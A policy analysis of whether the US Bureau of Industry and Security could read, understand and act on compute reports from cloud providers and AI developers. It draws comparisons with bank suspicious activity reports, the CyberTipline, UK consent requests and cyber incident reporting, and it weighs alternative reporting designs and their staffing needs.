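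Without such a check, the flags would go to agents who are already overloaded. In its 2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that each agent had an average of 19 leads in addition to open cases. For about 150 agents, that is some 2,850 leads. Another 418 would be an increase of 15%, and almost all of them would be false alarms. Agents would soon learn this and might reasonably leave leads from compute reports until last.

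The two missed violations may matter more than the 18 caught. The example assumes every violation is equally easy to spot, but a state-backed buyer with good lawyers will file cleaner paperwork than a careless startup. A screening method that catches 90% of all violations could therefore miss most of the dangerous ones.

### How much AI could help

Current AI models are best at the sorting part of this work. They can read a filing in seconds, translate a Chinese registry entry, recognize different spellings of a company's name, and do the arithmetic on operations and conversations. A model could also draft the question to the provider for an analyst to approve.

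If AI cut the human time for sorting each report from 30 minutes to three, sorting in the 33-person example would fall from 10,000 hours to 1,000. The escalated cases would still take 40,000 hours, so the total work would fall by only 18% and BIS would need 27 people. AI could save more time on research for the escalated cases. If 25 of the 40 hours in each case are desk work, and AI reduced them to five, the total would fall to 21,000 hours, or 14 people. About 70% of the remaining time would go to work such as interviewing the customer, checking facts with people abroad and getting decisions from officials.

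There is limited public evidence that BIS is close to such savings. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a paper the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote after Kessler's July 2026 testimony, argues that language models could take over some product classification and so speed up the bureau's license reviews. Classification is a good place to start, because the model compares a product's specifications with a written rule and an engineer can check the answer. Checking a compute report for completeness is similar, but deciding whether the report is true may require facts that aren't in any document.

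The Department of Commerce's *DOC Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) says that the department keeps a central list of AI uses so that its agencies can share them, prefers readily available products such as Microsoft's, and would benefit from more AI expertise and project management. An off-the-shelf assistant can summarize a report without much preparation, but connecting one to CUESS, the shipping data and a classified website is a large software project. The two increases that BIS requested for 2026 were for enforcement staff and specialized engineers.

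An AI developer would object if BIS used a competitor's model to analyze the developer's confidential training plans, even under a contract that barred the competitor from seeing them. BIS could avoid the problem by running an openly available model on government computers, though the analysis would be somewhat worse and BIS would have to maintain the system. Companies will also use AI to write their reports, and a provider that once wrote two paragraphs about a customer can now send 20 plausible pages at no extra cost.

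#### Testing an automated screen

BIS would need to know how many violations an AI screen missed, but the obvious test, rereading a random sample of the reports it did not flag, does not work well. In the example, two violations remain among 19,582 unflagged reports. Analysts who reread 1,000 of those reports would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one. If they found none, they could hardly tell whether the screen had caught 90% of violations or 60%.

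A better method is to plant test reports based on past smuggling cases, with altered names and figures, and count how many the screen flags. Security agencies test airport screeners this way. BIS has many old cases about smuggled goods but few about rented computing power, so for some time its tests would depend on its staff's guesses about what a violator would do.

#### Steps that AI leaves largely unchanged

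An AI tool cannot visit a data center and ask to see who is using the machines. In 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers in ten cities abroad. Of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for diversion risk, only Singapore had an officer. A year later, Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, but visits would still be scarce. AI can help choose which data center to visit. It can also analyze the usage logs that an officer brings back, if the operator has not altered them.

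Legal action requires evidence that someone can defend at a hearing or in court. BIS might question a company based on an AI tool's score, but it would need documents and witnesses to impose a penalty. AI can organize the file and may save the lawyers a good deal of time, but it cannot shorten the time a company is entitled to for its response.

Decisions by senior officials could become a bigger constraint if AI speeds up the steps that come before those decisions. Transport Topics notes that the regulations give the under secretary a defined role in license appeals but none in ordinary applications, although Under Secretary Kessler reportedly has a veto over nearly all of those applications.

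### What BIS could do with each type of report

BIS can act quickly on a convincing report by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that certain exports now need a license. Kessler said such letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, according to S&P Global. BIS could use one to stop a seller from sending more chips to a suspicious data center without waiting for an Entity List decision. The letter binds only the companies that receive it, and it does not cover chips the data center already has unless the operator also gets a letter about transfers.

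The table gives a judgment on each type of report, based on the bureau's present capacity. "Read" means that a person or human-supervised software looks at every report soon after it arrives.

| Report | Could BIS read it? | Could BIS understand it? | Could BIS act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| License application for a data center serving D:5 or Macau companies | Yes, but probably slowly | Mostly; linked sites and hidden parents need specialists | Yes, by refusing the license or adding conditions |
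| Exclusion note for an American buyer | Yes, unless companies file one per delivery | Yes for the buyer's headquarters; finding the actual users takes records or a visit | Yes, if the claim is false |
| Report on a commercial recommender system | Yes, if there are few | Seldom from the report alone | Yes, but only with technical evidence of another use |
| Cloud provider's yearly certification | Not promptly, with OICTS at its present size | Yes, but it describes procedures rather than customers | Against the provider, once a final rule existed |
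| Cloud customer reports, 20,000 a year | Only with AI sorting or many more staff | A small share | In a few cases, mainly where the chips are abroad |
| Foreign customer's training run, above 10^26 operations | Yes | Mostly, with technical help on the training and time to trace the owner | Yes under the 2024 proposal; much less under current export rules |
| American developer's quarterly report | Yes | Yes, with CAISI's help and a few specialists | It could ask questions, but not stop the training |

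BIS's ability to act on cloud reports depends partly on a power that the government has but has not put into a final rule. OICTS officials told GAO that their office is responsible for carrying out the 2021 executive order on foreign cloud customers. A final rule under that order could include the account restrictions proposed in January 2024, which would also apply to customers of American data centers. BIS could then act on a report that it can now do little more than file, as long as someone read it while the customer was still renting the chips.

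## What happened when other agencies received more reports than they could process

Agencies other than BIS have received mandatory reports from companies for decades. American banks send the government millions of reports on suspicious customers each year, and online platforms send tens of millions on child sexual abuse. A 2022 law will also require reports of cyberattacks. No agency could read all of these closely, but some reports that nobody read on arrival later helped solve cases.

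### Suspicious activity reports

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects, or has reason to suspect, that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves illegal money or has no lawful explanation. It normally has 30 days to file and may not tell the customer. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury Department bureau that keeps them in a database other agencies can search.

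FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Banks and other businesses also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which cover cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anything looks wrong. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN.

FinCEN has had only about 300 employees in recent years, or one for every 16,000 suspicious activity reports it receives annually. If everyone at FinCEN, including the lawyers and computer staff, spent 1,500 hours a year reading them, each report would get less than six minutes. FinCEN doesn't attempt this. In fiscal 2025, it wrote about 540 analytical reports for police and other users, and otherwise left them to search for what they needed.

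Estimates of how many reports get used depend on what counts as use. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million internal alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates use, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and banks want lighter reporting duties.

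In a 2020 audit, GAO surveyed investigators and estimated that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. In a later audit, it found that law enforcement had looked at only about 5% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Both findings can be true because most investigators can use the database even if they never open most of the reports in it.

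### Why banks file too much

Bankers and regulators have long complained of defensive filing, in which a bank reports doubtful or harmless transactions to avoid being punished for missing an illicit one. The economist Előd Takáts built the first formal model of the problem in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006; final journal version 2011).

In the model, a bank watches its customers' transactions, judges how suspicious each one is, and decides which to report. It never knows for certain whether a transaction is money laundering. The government has limited resources and uses the reports to choose what to investigate. If the government later discovers money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank pays no fine for a useless report.

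A simplified version shows how this leads to too many reports. Let *q* be the bank's estimate of the chance that a transaction is laundering, *d* the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering, *F* the fine, and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by filing whenever the expected fine is larger than the cost:

*q* × *d* × *F* > *c*, or *q* > *c* ÷ (*d* × *F*)

A higher fine therefore makes the bank report less suspicious transactions. Suppose that a report costs $200 and the government discovers 10% of unreported laundering. The bank has 1,000 transactions with a 10% chance of being laundering, 9,000 with a 1% chance, and 90,000 with a 0.05% chance. The government can investigate 500 reports and cannot tell which are the stronger ones:

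| Fine | Bank reports when the chance exceeds | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases found in 500 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| $1 million | 0.2% | 10,000 | 190 | 9 or 10 |
| $10 million | 0.02% | 100,000 | 235 | 1 |

With the smallest fine, the bank reports nothing. Raising the fine to $100,000 helps a great deal, but raising it further does harm. At $10 million, the bank reports every laundering case it has, but the government finds almost none of them, no more than it would by checking 500 transactions at random.

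Excessive reporting also discourages a bank from monitoring its customers. Monitoring costs money, and a bank that will report everyone anyway gains nothing from telling good customers from bad. Lowering the cost of filing has the same effect as raising the fine, because the bank's behavior depends only on the ratio of the two. If AI software cut the cost of a report from $200 to $20, the bank would behave as if the fine had risen tenfold.

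The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that the government cannot rank the reports. Banks usually know which of their reports are weak but have no reason to say so, because a report marked "probably harmless" would look bad if the customer turned out to be a criminal. But reports contain names, amounts and a written account, which let investigators do some ranking. The banks in the 2018 survey also dismissed about 96% of their alerts before filing anything. Actual dilution is therefore much milder than the last row shows.

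#### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts found that US data from around 2001 fit the model. Fines and reports both rose, while money laundering prosecutions did not keep pace. This is suggestive, but prosecutors were also shifting their attention to terrorism in those years, and a prosecution can come several years after a report.

Penalties may also encourage banks to over-report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had failed to monitor and report suspicious transactions. Banks do not pay comparable penalties for reporting too much. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that the rules did not require them to document each decision not to file a report. This suggests officials thought some banks were filing reports just to avoid having to document why they hadn't.

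The best evidence on the other side comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data on inspections and on the quality of each bank's reports. It compares how reporting changed at inspected banks with how it changed at others over the same period. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities then intervened in some way. They filed more high-quality reports as well as more poor ones.

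This result shows that more pressure does not always bring in worse information, which is consistent with the model. Italian banks may have been reporting too little, as in the top row of the table, in which case more pressure should help. An inspector can also read a bank's reports and object to careless ones, whereas a fine for a missed case only gives the bank a reason to miss fewer. The Italian study is good evidence that an agency can demand more reports without making them worse, provided that it has enough staff to inspect the filers.

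### Reports that investigators find later

Supporters of bank reporting reply that it does not matter much whether anyone reads a report when it arrives, because an investigator can find it later by searching the database for a name. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, but only 2.5 million came through its own search tool, which 464 agencies can use. Federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems made the rest. Many of those searches were presumably automatic, so the total does not show how often a person read a report.

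The figures from the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) are more informative. In fiscal 2025 the division searched bank reports in 94% of its cases, and in 88.6% of the cases it opened, at least one report concerned the main subject. But only 11.7% of its investigations began with a report, so investigators far more often find reports after they already have a suspect. Guy Ficco, the division's chief, nonetheless called data from bank reports "often the first signal that something isn't right", according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

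The division has recently opened about 2,700 investigations a year. If it opened as many in 2025, about 280 of them started from a suspicious activity report, while all institutions together filed 4.8 million reports. Other agencies also start cases from these reports, so the share that leads to an investigation is higher than 280 in 4.8 million.

The FBI's figures show a similar pattern. In five of its programs, the share of active investigations with links to bank reports ranged from 15% for terrorism to 48% for organized drug crime. In total, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports named subjects in those programs, or one in every 240 filed that year.

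A link does not prove that the report helped. Anyone who runs a cash business will appear in currency transaction reports, so the IRS would find some of those reports whether or not the owner had cheated. FinCEN surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 90% said the data helped them identify new leads. But people who find a database useless tend not to use it, and FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show.

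Still, the reply is strong for bank reports. A bank usually knows its customer's legal name and taxpayer number, hundreds of agencies search the same database, and financial crimes often take years to investigate. A seven-year-old report can complete the money trail in a fraud case. The value of such a report depends more on those conditions than on how many people FinCEN employs.

### Child abuse reports that police could not rank

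The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reports of online child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires an American platform that becomes aware of child sexual abuse material to report it there, as Pfefferkorn explains in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. NCMEC staff try to locate the reported user and pass the report to the right police force.

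NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023. Stanford University researchers interviewed dozens of people at technology companies, police forces and NCMEC about what happened to the reports. In April 2024, they reported that the system leads to children being rescued and offenders being prosecuted, but that police could not accurately decide which reports to investigate first. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarizes the findings.

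Volume was only part of the reason. Two reports might each describe one image uploaded by one account, even if one user was a man abusing a child and the other was a teenager who had shared a tasteless meme. Many platforms left out details that would have distinguished the two, such as information about the user or a mark showing that the image was a known meme. NCMEC had trouble improving its software quickly, partly because technology companies paid engineers more. If no employee of the platform had looked at a file, NCMEC and the police often could not legally open it without a warrant, so an officer might need a judge's permission to find out whether a report deserved attention.

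*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn 2024) describes several improvements made within months of the study. In May 2024, the REPORT Act began requiring platforms to keep the evidence behind a report for a year instead of 90 days, which gives investigators more time. NCMEC also began letting platforms combine reports about the same viral image. Partly for that reason, the number of reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024. Those reports covered about 29 million separate incidents, so the number of incidents fell less than the number of reports.

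Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million reports related to AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon. Amazon had found the material while screening data for training AI models. It was following the law and its reports were accurate, but they were nearly useless to the police because they gave too little information about where the material came from.

Having few filers had not protected the CyberTipline before that either. Meta's services, mainly Facebook and Instagram, sent about 85% of the 2023 reports.

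### British consent requests, where silence becomes permission

British banks file suspicious activity reports with the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency. A bank or other business that suspects a transaction involves criminal property can also ask for consent before going ahead, because completing the transaction without consent could itself be a crime. Such a request is officially called a "defence against money laundering" (DAML) and is based on sections 335 and 336 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UKFIU publishes best practice guidance regarding SARs regime* (2025).

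After a request arrives, the agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does not respond in that time, the law treats consent as given and the bank may proceed. A refusal starts a second period of 31 days, in which investigators can seek a court order to freeze the money. A court can extend this period by up to 186 days. If the period ends without a freezing order, the bank may proceed.

If Parliament had let banks wait indefinitely for an answer, innocent customers would have lost access to their money whenever the agency fell behind. The deadline shifts the risk to the public. An overloaded agency would approve suspicious payments by failing to read the requests in time, and the bank would have a legal defense it lacked before asking.

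In practice the agency has kept up. It received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, including 57,666 requests for consent, and denied criminals a record £382.6 million through those requests, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners. The requests averaged about 230 each working day. The average decision took 2.8 days, down from 3.11 the year before, according to AAT Comment, an accountants' news site. The deadline probably helps, because a manager who lets a request lapse has approved it and may have to explain why. The law sets no such deadline for the other 809,000 reports, so ignoring one has no comparable effect.

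In January 2023 the government raised the value below which banks could proceed with a payment without asking permission from £250 to £1,000. The National Crime Agency's *UKFIU Annual Report 2023-2024* says that requests then fell, with no marked effect on the amount of money denied to criminals. It also reports a 61% increase in refusals where police had no earlier investigation, so staff were finding new cases in the requests themselves. The finding about money denied to criminals is less certain than it sounds, because a few large cases can change the amount seized a lot from year to year. But payments of a few hundred pounds are unlikely to have made much difference.

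US export licensing has a limited version of the same mechanism, since another department that misses its 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection. BIS itself has no such rule. Its average processing time in 2025 was 62 days, so if applications had been approved automatically after seven working days without a reply, BIS would have approved a great many of them unread.

An exporter that meets the conditions of the November 2026 rule needs no license, and unlike the British system, the rule does not appear to give BIS a waiting period in which to object. Even if BIS read every exclusion note within a week, the chips could already have left.

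### Cyberattack reports before they begin

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the closest parallel to a new compute reporting rule, because an agency has had to prepare for reports it has never received. The law will require companies in fields such as energy, health care and communications to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

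CISA's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in April 2024, would cover about 316,000 organizations. CISA expected 25,507 reports in the first year. It assumed that 5% of the organizations would have a reportable incident and that half of those incidents would need a follow-up report, then added reports of ransom payments. When CISA changed the 5% to 2% or 10%, along with other assumptions, its estimates ranged from 9,681 to 57,149 reports. The high estimate is almost six times the low one, which is too wide a range for an agency to plan its hiring around.

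CISA asked for $116 million and 122 employees to handle the reports in fiscal 2025, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *CISA Requests $116M to Fund Cyber Incident Reporting Initiative*. Each employee would handle about 209 reports a year under the main estimate, or nearly one every working day, and 468 under the high estimate. Under either estimate, CISA planned to give each report far more attention than FinCEN could. Jen Easterly (2024), then CISA's director, told House appropriators that the agency would need the money to use the information.

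CISA estimated that its reporting scheme would cost the government $1.2 billion from 2023 to 2033, or about $5,700 for each of the 210,525 reports it expected. At that rate, 20,000 cloud customer reports a year would cost BIS $114 million, nearly half of its 2026 budget. The 33 people in the earlier staffing example would earn about $5.3 million a year. CISA's figure includes new computer systems, checks for personal information, and warnings to other possible victims, and BIS would need much less of some of these. Even so, the salaries of the people who read the reports may be only a small part of what a reporting scheme costs.

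CISA has been slow to prepare. In March 2024 it planned to build a ticketing system, a web application for reports and other tools, according to Federal News Network's *Biden budget request includes $13B for cybersecurity, continuing upward trend* (2024). Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) reported that the agency was still creating the ticketing system and the web portal more than two years later, and raised doubts about how well it could process the reports.

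CISA's staffing has also become uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the President's 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions and leave the agency with 2,865 employees. However, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that in September the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 people to rebuild its main teams. It is unclear how many of them would work on incident reports.

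CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Many companies had asked for narrower coverage and better coordination with other reporting rules, and some warned that the proposal would flood the agency with reports about minor incidents (Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA held public meetings in June 2026, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie took as a sign of how it might change the rule (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The final version went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

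Because of the delay, CISA learns of many attacks late or never. But if mandatory reporting had begun in 2025, when CISA lacked the computer systems and was losing staff, companies would probably have learned that nobody answered their reports. BIS's November 2026 rule took effect immediately, so BIS had no similar period to prepare.

### Which failures would affect compute reports

#### Dilution

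Dilution happens when a filer has to judge what looks suspicious and is penalized only for reporting too little. A rule that told cloud providers to report suspicious customers would have this problem. Renting 1,024 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each costs about $4.4 million. If BIS treated the rental as the transaction, the maximum fine of twice its value would be about $8.8 million. If the government discovered one in ten missed cases and a report cost $500, the provider would save money by reporting any customer with more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being forbidden, which would include almost any foreign startup.

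Large companies have strong reasons to overfile because they have more to lose from a scandal than small companies do, and they can automate their reports. But BIS could get to know a dozen providers, which FinCEN can't do with 335,000 filers. An official who received 500 useless reports from one cloud company could call its compliance office and explain what was wrong with them. The CyberTipline's experience with Meta and Amazon suggests that such feedback does not happen by itself.

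Reports triggered by a fixed numerical threshold leave less to the filer's judgment. A developer either did or did not train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it gains nothing by reporting a smaller run. But fixed thresholds go out of date. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972, when $10,000 was worth more than $75,000 in today's money, and inflation has since pushed more harmless transactions above it. Training runs have grown much faster than prices, so a threshold set in operations would go out of date sooner.

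#### Delay

Delay would probably matter more for compute reports than for bank reports. If 3,000 reports are waiting and BIS reads 1,000 a month, a new one waits three months. A money laundering investigation can tolerate that delay, but a customer that rented chips for 60 days would by then have finished training and left with the model.

Reports can wait a long time even when there are few filers, because one large provider can send thousands of them. Delays would matter less for quarterly reports from AI developers. Under the September 2024 proposal, these would cover plans up to six months ahead, so an analyst could take several weeks to review a filing and still ask questions before the training run began.

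#### Unread files

A few analysts could keep up with quarterly filings from AI developers, but BIS would have to skim 20,000 cloud customer reports or leave many unread. Searching those reports later would be less useful than searching bank reports, partly because BIS's records are scattered. Most people also keep the same taxpayer number for life, whereas a cloud customer that wants to hide can rent through a new company with a new name and number. Because a late discovery could not undo the training, its main use would be to punish someone.

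Stored reports would still help an agent who already had a tip. For example, the agent could search for every provider that had rented to a Chinese developer's shell company, which might reveal other shell companies. 20,000 short reports in a standard format would be more useful for this than a few long ones.

#### Weaker deterrence

A reporting duty deters customers only if they think a report might lead to action. When too many reports dilute the useful ones, money launderers have less to fear, because each investigation is less likely to reach them. Compute customers would learn the same from experience. If a company rented chips under a false description, saw nothing happen and rented more, it would have good reason to think that nobody was checking, and its lawyers and suppliers would soon hear of it.

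Providers' own caution limits the harm from unprocessed reports. A bank that reports the same customer repeatedly often closes the account, partly to avoid the trouble of reporting again, and a cloud company might do the same without hearing from BIS. That would also drive away some innocent foreign customers, as banks have driven away charities and money transfer firms. Losing a cloud provider would hurt a customer more than losing a bank, because there are only a few large providers and thousands of banks.

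A guilty customer could still try another provider. Federal law partly addresses this problem for banks by letting them share suspicions about customers with one another. FinCEN counted more than 7,200 institutions registered to do so, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing. Compute reporting rules have so far not included a similar provision.

#### Data held at risk

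An agency that collects reports it cannot use still has to protect them. In 2020 journalists published the "FinCEN Files", based on more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports. A FinCEN adviser who had leaked reports to a reporter went to prison. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans and risk assessments for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the data, but it had to warn the companies. The law behind the chemical security program had expired six months before the breach, so CISA still held sensitive files for inspections it could no longer carry out.

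Before analyzing an incident report, CISA would have to protect the information in it. Under its proposed rule, the agency would check each report for personal information, delete any that had no connection to the threat, limit access to those who needed it, and store everything in systems that met a federal security standard.

This failure would apply fully to compute reports, and having few, large filers makes it worse. The collection would be small enough for a thief to copy in minutes, and each report could do more damage. A stolen bank report harms one customer and perhaps one investigation, but a rival government that obtained a single quarterly filing from a leading AI developer could learn how large the next training run would be, who held the model weights and how the company protected them.

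BIS is also an obvious target for hackers. In 2006 hackers working through Chinese servers got so far into its computers that the bureau cut off its employees' internet access and replaced hundreds of machines. In 2023 Chinese hackers read Commerce Secretary Raimondo's email. The September 2024 proposal would have had companies send their first notice by email. Collecting compute reports can be worth the risk of theft if someone uses them.

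## Fitting reporting duties to the agency's capacity

BIS can reword a reporting duty faster than it can hire and train people, and much of the work a duty creates depends on its wording. An American cloud provider might have 5,000 foreign business customers, of whom 40 rent clusters above the November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s. If the provider had to report on every customer each quarter, it would send BIS 20,000 reports a year, and only 160 would concern clusters above the threshold.

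### Asking for fewer reports

With a size threshold, the provider would file 160 reports a year, and BIS would have more than 99% less receiving, sorting and matching to do. Investigative work would fall less, because violations matter most in large clusters and a larger share of the remaining reports would deserve research.

Chinese companies probably rent a manageable number of such clusters. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China rents the equivalent of at least 670,000 H100s through the cloud. If all of that capacity were in clusters of 760 chips, there would be about 880 clusters. A threshold of 10,000 chips would cut the maximum number of clusters to 67, but it would have excluded the 2,048-chip cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

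BIS used a very high threshold in its September 2024 proposal, and it could still change the threshold in the November rule. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise in their comments. Companies will presumably ask for a higher threshold. BIS needs almost no resources to run a threshold, but it has to raise it as chips improve or the number of filers will keep growing.

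Exception reporting selects customers by risk instead of size. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses this approach for chip factories. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the factories objective tests for spotting risky orders and directs reporting toward newer customers. A similar rule for cloud providers might require a report when a customer is less than two years old and rents more than 100 chips, when another company pays the bill, or when the provider cannot identify the customer's ultimate parent. The provider would file 100 reports if 2% of its customers met one of these tests in a year.

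Fixed tests leave less room for defensive filing than an instruction to report anything suspicious. They can also catch a small renter that a size threshold misses. But a buyer that reads the rule can avoid the tests by renting through an older company and paying its own bills. Writing good tests also takes experienced rule writers, and BIS has been losing them.

The legal definition of a cloud service could affect the number of filings as much as either design. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS wants to add platform as a service, where the provider also manages the software that customers build on, because a barred customer could train a model on it too. The House version appears to extend to finished software used over the internet, including AI models. If BIS based a reporting duty on that definition and set no size threshold,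 an AI company might have to report on every foreign business that uses its chatbot.

### Leaving the records with companies

Under the January 2024 proposal, most customer records would have stayed with the provider, and the November rule treats customer checks in much the same way. BIS receives little until it asks, so it spends almost no time receiving and sorting filings. If the provider sent one yearly certification and BIS asked about 25 customers, BIS would receive 26 filings. The provider pays for collecting and storing the records.

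BIS seems willing to use its power to demand records. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* cited 2025 press reports that the bureau was issuing more administrative subpoenas. The weakness of relying on these demands is that an agent needs a lead before making one. The agent cannot search every provider's records for one name, although a dozen letters would cover the largest providers.

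Random audits would partly make up for the lack of leads. BIS would pick customers at random and examine the provider's files on them, so every customer would face some chance of inspection. BIS would have little sorting to do, but each audit would take as much research as an escalated report. Audits abroad would also need the same officers who carry out end-use checks.

BIS can learn little about rare violations from a small sample. If it audited 50 of the 5,000 customers and found nothing wrong, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 300 customers. (When *n* random checks find nothing, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.) Audits are more useful for testing whether the provider does its own checks properly, since a careless provider will probably have poor files on many customers.

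### Standard forms

A machine-readable form has fixed fields for the customer's registration number, the type and number of chips, the data center and the dates. Software can reject an incomplete form at once and match customers by registration number. This reduces the work of sorting and matching, but not of interviewing a customer or deciding on a penalty.

In 2022, CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* called for better data tools, partly to help BIS assess license applications faster, according to ExecutiveGov's news summary, *CSIS*. A standard reporting form would be cheap, but connecting it to the bureau's license and shipping records would cost far more. Representative Crow's proposal of $25 million a year gives an idea of the scale. Easier filing also encourages defensive filing, so a standard form works best with a fixed threshold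 or fixed tests.

### The provider's filings under each design

The table assumes half an hour to sort a report, or three minutes with a standard form and software. It also assumes 40 hours to research a customer and 1,500 productive hours per employee. The numbers of customers researched are invented.

| Design | Filings a year | Customers researched | Hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer, each quarter | 20,000 | 250 | 20,000 | 13 |
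| The same on a standard form | 20,000 records in 4 files | 250 | 11,000 | 7 |
| The 40 large clusters, each quarter | 160 | 10 | 480 | 0.3 |
| Defined exceptions | 100 | 20 | 850 | 0.6 |
| Records on request | 26 | 25 | 1,010 | 0.7 |
| Random audits | 50 | 50 | 2,030 | 1.4 |
| Large clusters plus 25 random audits | 185 | 35 | 1,490 | 1.0 |

Full reporting takes 13 people here, compared with 33 in the earlier example with 20,000 reports, because each customer appears in four reports and BIS researches it only once a year. For a dozen similar providers, full reporting would take about 160 people, more than a third of the bureau's staff in spring 2026, while the combined design in the last row would take 12.

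The designs that require less review also miss some cases. Suppose three shell companies with the same hidden parent each rent 300 H100s in one data center. The size threshold would miss them, and 50 random audits would have only a 3% chance of including at least one. Exception reports might catch them if the companies were new or shared a payer. Full reporting would include all three, but an analyst would still have to notice the connection between them in a set of 20,000 reports.

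### Paying for the work

Under a fixed threshold, fees would not change these counts. At the bureau's average pay of $159,000, a fee of about $860 on each of the 185 filings in the combined design would pay for the one employee that design requires. The 40 large customers would together pay the provider at least $530 million a year for their chips (760 chips each at $2 an hour), so the fees would be negligible by comparison. Where filers have to judge what is suspicious, a fee would also discourage weak reports, because it would raise the cost of filing in Takáts's model.

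The legal obstacle to fees is larger than the cost. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for license applications, so fees on licensees would need a new law. That ban might not cover a fee on compute reports, but BIS would still need permission from Congress to keep the money. If BIS depended on filing fees, it would also have a reason to keep collecting reports it did not need.

Rewards for whistleblowers can bring in information that a data center's owner would not report, such as an engineer's knowledge that the servers on display are dummies. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Republican Senator Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report chip smuggling to BIS a share of the resulting fines. Taxpayers would not fund the rewards, but BIS would need staff to sort the tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which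 runs a similar program, received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Good tips need less matching than compute reports because they usually name the suspect, but they go straight to agents who are already short of time.

Congress could also provide for staff whenever it creates a reporting duty. The law could set a minimum number of employees or authorize funding for them, but BIS cannot spend money until Congress appropriates it. If the budget does not grow, meeting the minimum in one office would take people from another. A stricter law could delay the duty until BIS fills a set number of positions. That would prevent unread reports, but it would give companies that dislike the duty a reason to lobby against the hiring.

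### Where the bills and proposals stand

None of the main reform texts of 2026 would give BIS more money to read compute reports. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) on June 18. A House version led by Representative Michael McCaul had already passed the Foreign Affairs Committee 43 to 1, according to the Office of Senator Kevin Cramer's *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*. Kim said he was seeking more funding separately through the appropriations process.

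The House text would create at least eight technical advisory committees, including one on computing that would cover semiconductors and AI. McCaul (2026) also offered the text as an addition to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Committee members would be specialists from industry, universities and national security. They would sign nondisclosure agreements, and each committee would meet at least every 120 days. The committees could help BIS set a sensible threshold or design a form, but they could not read the filings every day, and companies would not want a competitor's employee to see them anyway.

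McCaul's text would also require Commerce to review the 2025 rule for chip factories and report to Congress within 120 days. That review could provide the first official evidence on how well exception reporting works for chips. BIS would have to publish the standards its officers use under a presumption of denial, which could save some applicants from filing hopeless requests.

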